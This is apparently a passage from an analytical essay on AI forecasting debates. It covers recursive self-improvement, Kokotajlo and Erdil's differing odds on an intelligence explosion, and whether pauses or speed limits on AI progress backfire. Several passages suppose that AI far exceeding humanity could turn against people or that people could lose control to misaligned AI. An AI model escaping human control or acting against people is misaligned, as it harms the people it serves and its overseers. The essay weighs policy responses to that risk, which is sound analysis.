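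In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered some of the objections readers had raised. Cindy Wu argued that most of the difficulty in making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measurable ones that a system can't game. Patel listed measures he thought would work, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. On training data, he cited a study he had funded that covered data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in models than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate more. Patel concluded that an AI that was good at machine learning could improve data in these ways without expertise in anything else.

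Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest on testing. A computer can check a finished proof with little time or computing power, but checking a new way of training large models eventually requires training a large model. Scoring the trained model is easy, but an AI researcher might still have to wait weeks for each one, and companies have a limited number of chips. Patel has good evidence that AI can search for better methods, but less evidence that it can test them as quickly as it tests proofs.

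### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Two weeks after announcing his change of mind, Patel brought together *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Jane Street had also invited both to its October panel. Patel expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought they would.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differed most over whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil attributed the difference to the software-only loop, which he said might bring ten years of progress in six months. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements to produce that much progress, and Erdil thought the evidence was too thin to make this likely. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in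 2027, and he expected AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

This gap is small compared with earlier ones. Moving Erdil from 20% to 50% would take two bits of evidence, meaning evidence four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, moving the median skeptic to the concerned group's estimate would have taken nearly eight bits. Erdil and Kokotajlo both said that their odds were not hugely different, that either set of odds called for a serious plan, and that nobody had one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. That position directly challenges Amodei's approach, which combines talks with China and a determination to stay ahead of it.

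Their forecasts for later years are further apart. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicted AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year.

Another crux they named was how AI systems would treat people once those systems greatly exceeded humanity in number and ability. One question was how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. How AI would treat people can matter more than the odds of an explosion. Someone who gives a 50% chance of an explosion and a 10% chance that the resulting AI would turn against people sees a 5% risk. Someone who puts those chances at 20% and 50% sees a 10% risk, despite thinking an explosion is less likely.

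Kokotajlo thought that unless someone substantially slowed the companies down, people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. Erdil thought it was too early to pause. Patel took the episode's subtitle from the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that view, people may be able to pause only once or for a limited time, and they will make better use of a pause when the danger is more obvious. This argument fails if the loop moves too fast for anyone to notice the danger and react, which Kokotajlo considers likely and Erdil doesn't.

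### Whether a pause makes later progress more abrupt

An older argument against pausing, which Nora Belrose gave in her interview with Euan McLean, is that progress would be faster and harder to control once the pause ended. Chip factories would keep running and researchers would keep having ideas during the pause, so companies could later make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually.

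Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models normally grows fourfold in a year. Governments ban larger models for a year, but companies keep buying chips, and when the ban ends they take three months to reach the fourfold increase. The ban delays that increase by three months, from month 12 to month 15. It also replaces a year of gradual improvement with a year of no change followed by three months of rapid change.

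That is a bad trade if safety researchers need to study each slightly stronger model as it appears, because the ban has taken away most of the time they could have spent doing so. But if they still have a lot to learn from the models they already have, the ban has given them a year to catch up. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is about how much researchers can learn from existing models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have wasted time because they could have learned little from the models available then, but that they could learn a great deal from those of 2026.

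The feedback loop strengthens the objection. In the simple model with *r* at 2, software improved without limit within about 20 months. If companies quadrupled their chips during the pause, and research sped up in proportion, the same process would take about five months. A pause that begins just before AI takes over AI research and lets companies keep adding chips could therefore make a fast takeoff much faster. With *r* at 0.7, the extra chips would speed up every doubling, but each would still take longer than the last.

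Supporters of a slowdown can answer by proposing limits on what builds up during it. If a pause on larger models also covered chip production, fewer chips would accumulate. Christiano's proposed pause covers algorithmic progress, so better algorithms would not pile up, though chips still might. Companies can also use the time to work on measures that stay useful however fast progress resumes, such as protecting their models from theft.

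A speed limit avoids the sudden end of a pause, because companies would have to use their extra chips gradually. Both Amodei and the September warning proposed limits of this kind. But someone has to measure the speed of progress. If a law had capped it at 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking the law, since its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 even with months of access to the company's data. Companies also have to trust that their competitors, including those in China, are keeping to the limit.

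### Whether the explosion is the right question

Noah Smith wrote in November that people in AI safety may be having the wrong discussion. Almost every conversation he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether slowing AI could prevent an intelligence explosion. In his earlier introduction to Naam's essay, which he published on his blog, he had called himself agnostic about such an explosion and doubted that it mattered much in practice. He thought AI was already superhuman in many respects, and he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027".

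William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought had reached a related conclusion in March 2025. They argued that people should expect very rapid technological development even without a software feedback loop, even if companies soon stopped increasing their computing power, and even if algorithms improved more slowly. On their account, the problems people associate with an explosion, such as new weapons and concentrated power, would arrive without one.

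*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The belief that AI will soon improve itself, become superintelligent and transform the world combines both. Naam accepts the direction but doubts the speed, as does Erdil to a lesser extent.

Smith is right about measures that people need whether a dangerous model arrives in 2027 or several years later, such as protecting hospital computers and auditing AI companies. But the 13 years between 2027 and 2040 are enough time to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors and learn from several generations of models. The value of a speed limit on automated research also depends on whether the explosion happens. The limit might be the most important law anyone passes in 2027 if Kokotajlo is right, but if Naam is right, the loop would have faded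 by itself and the limit would mostly have delayed useful technology.
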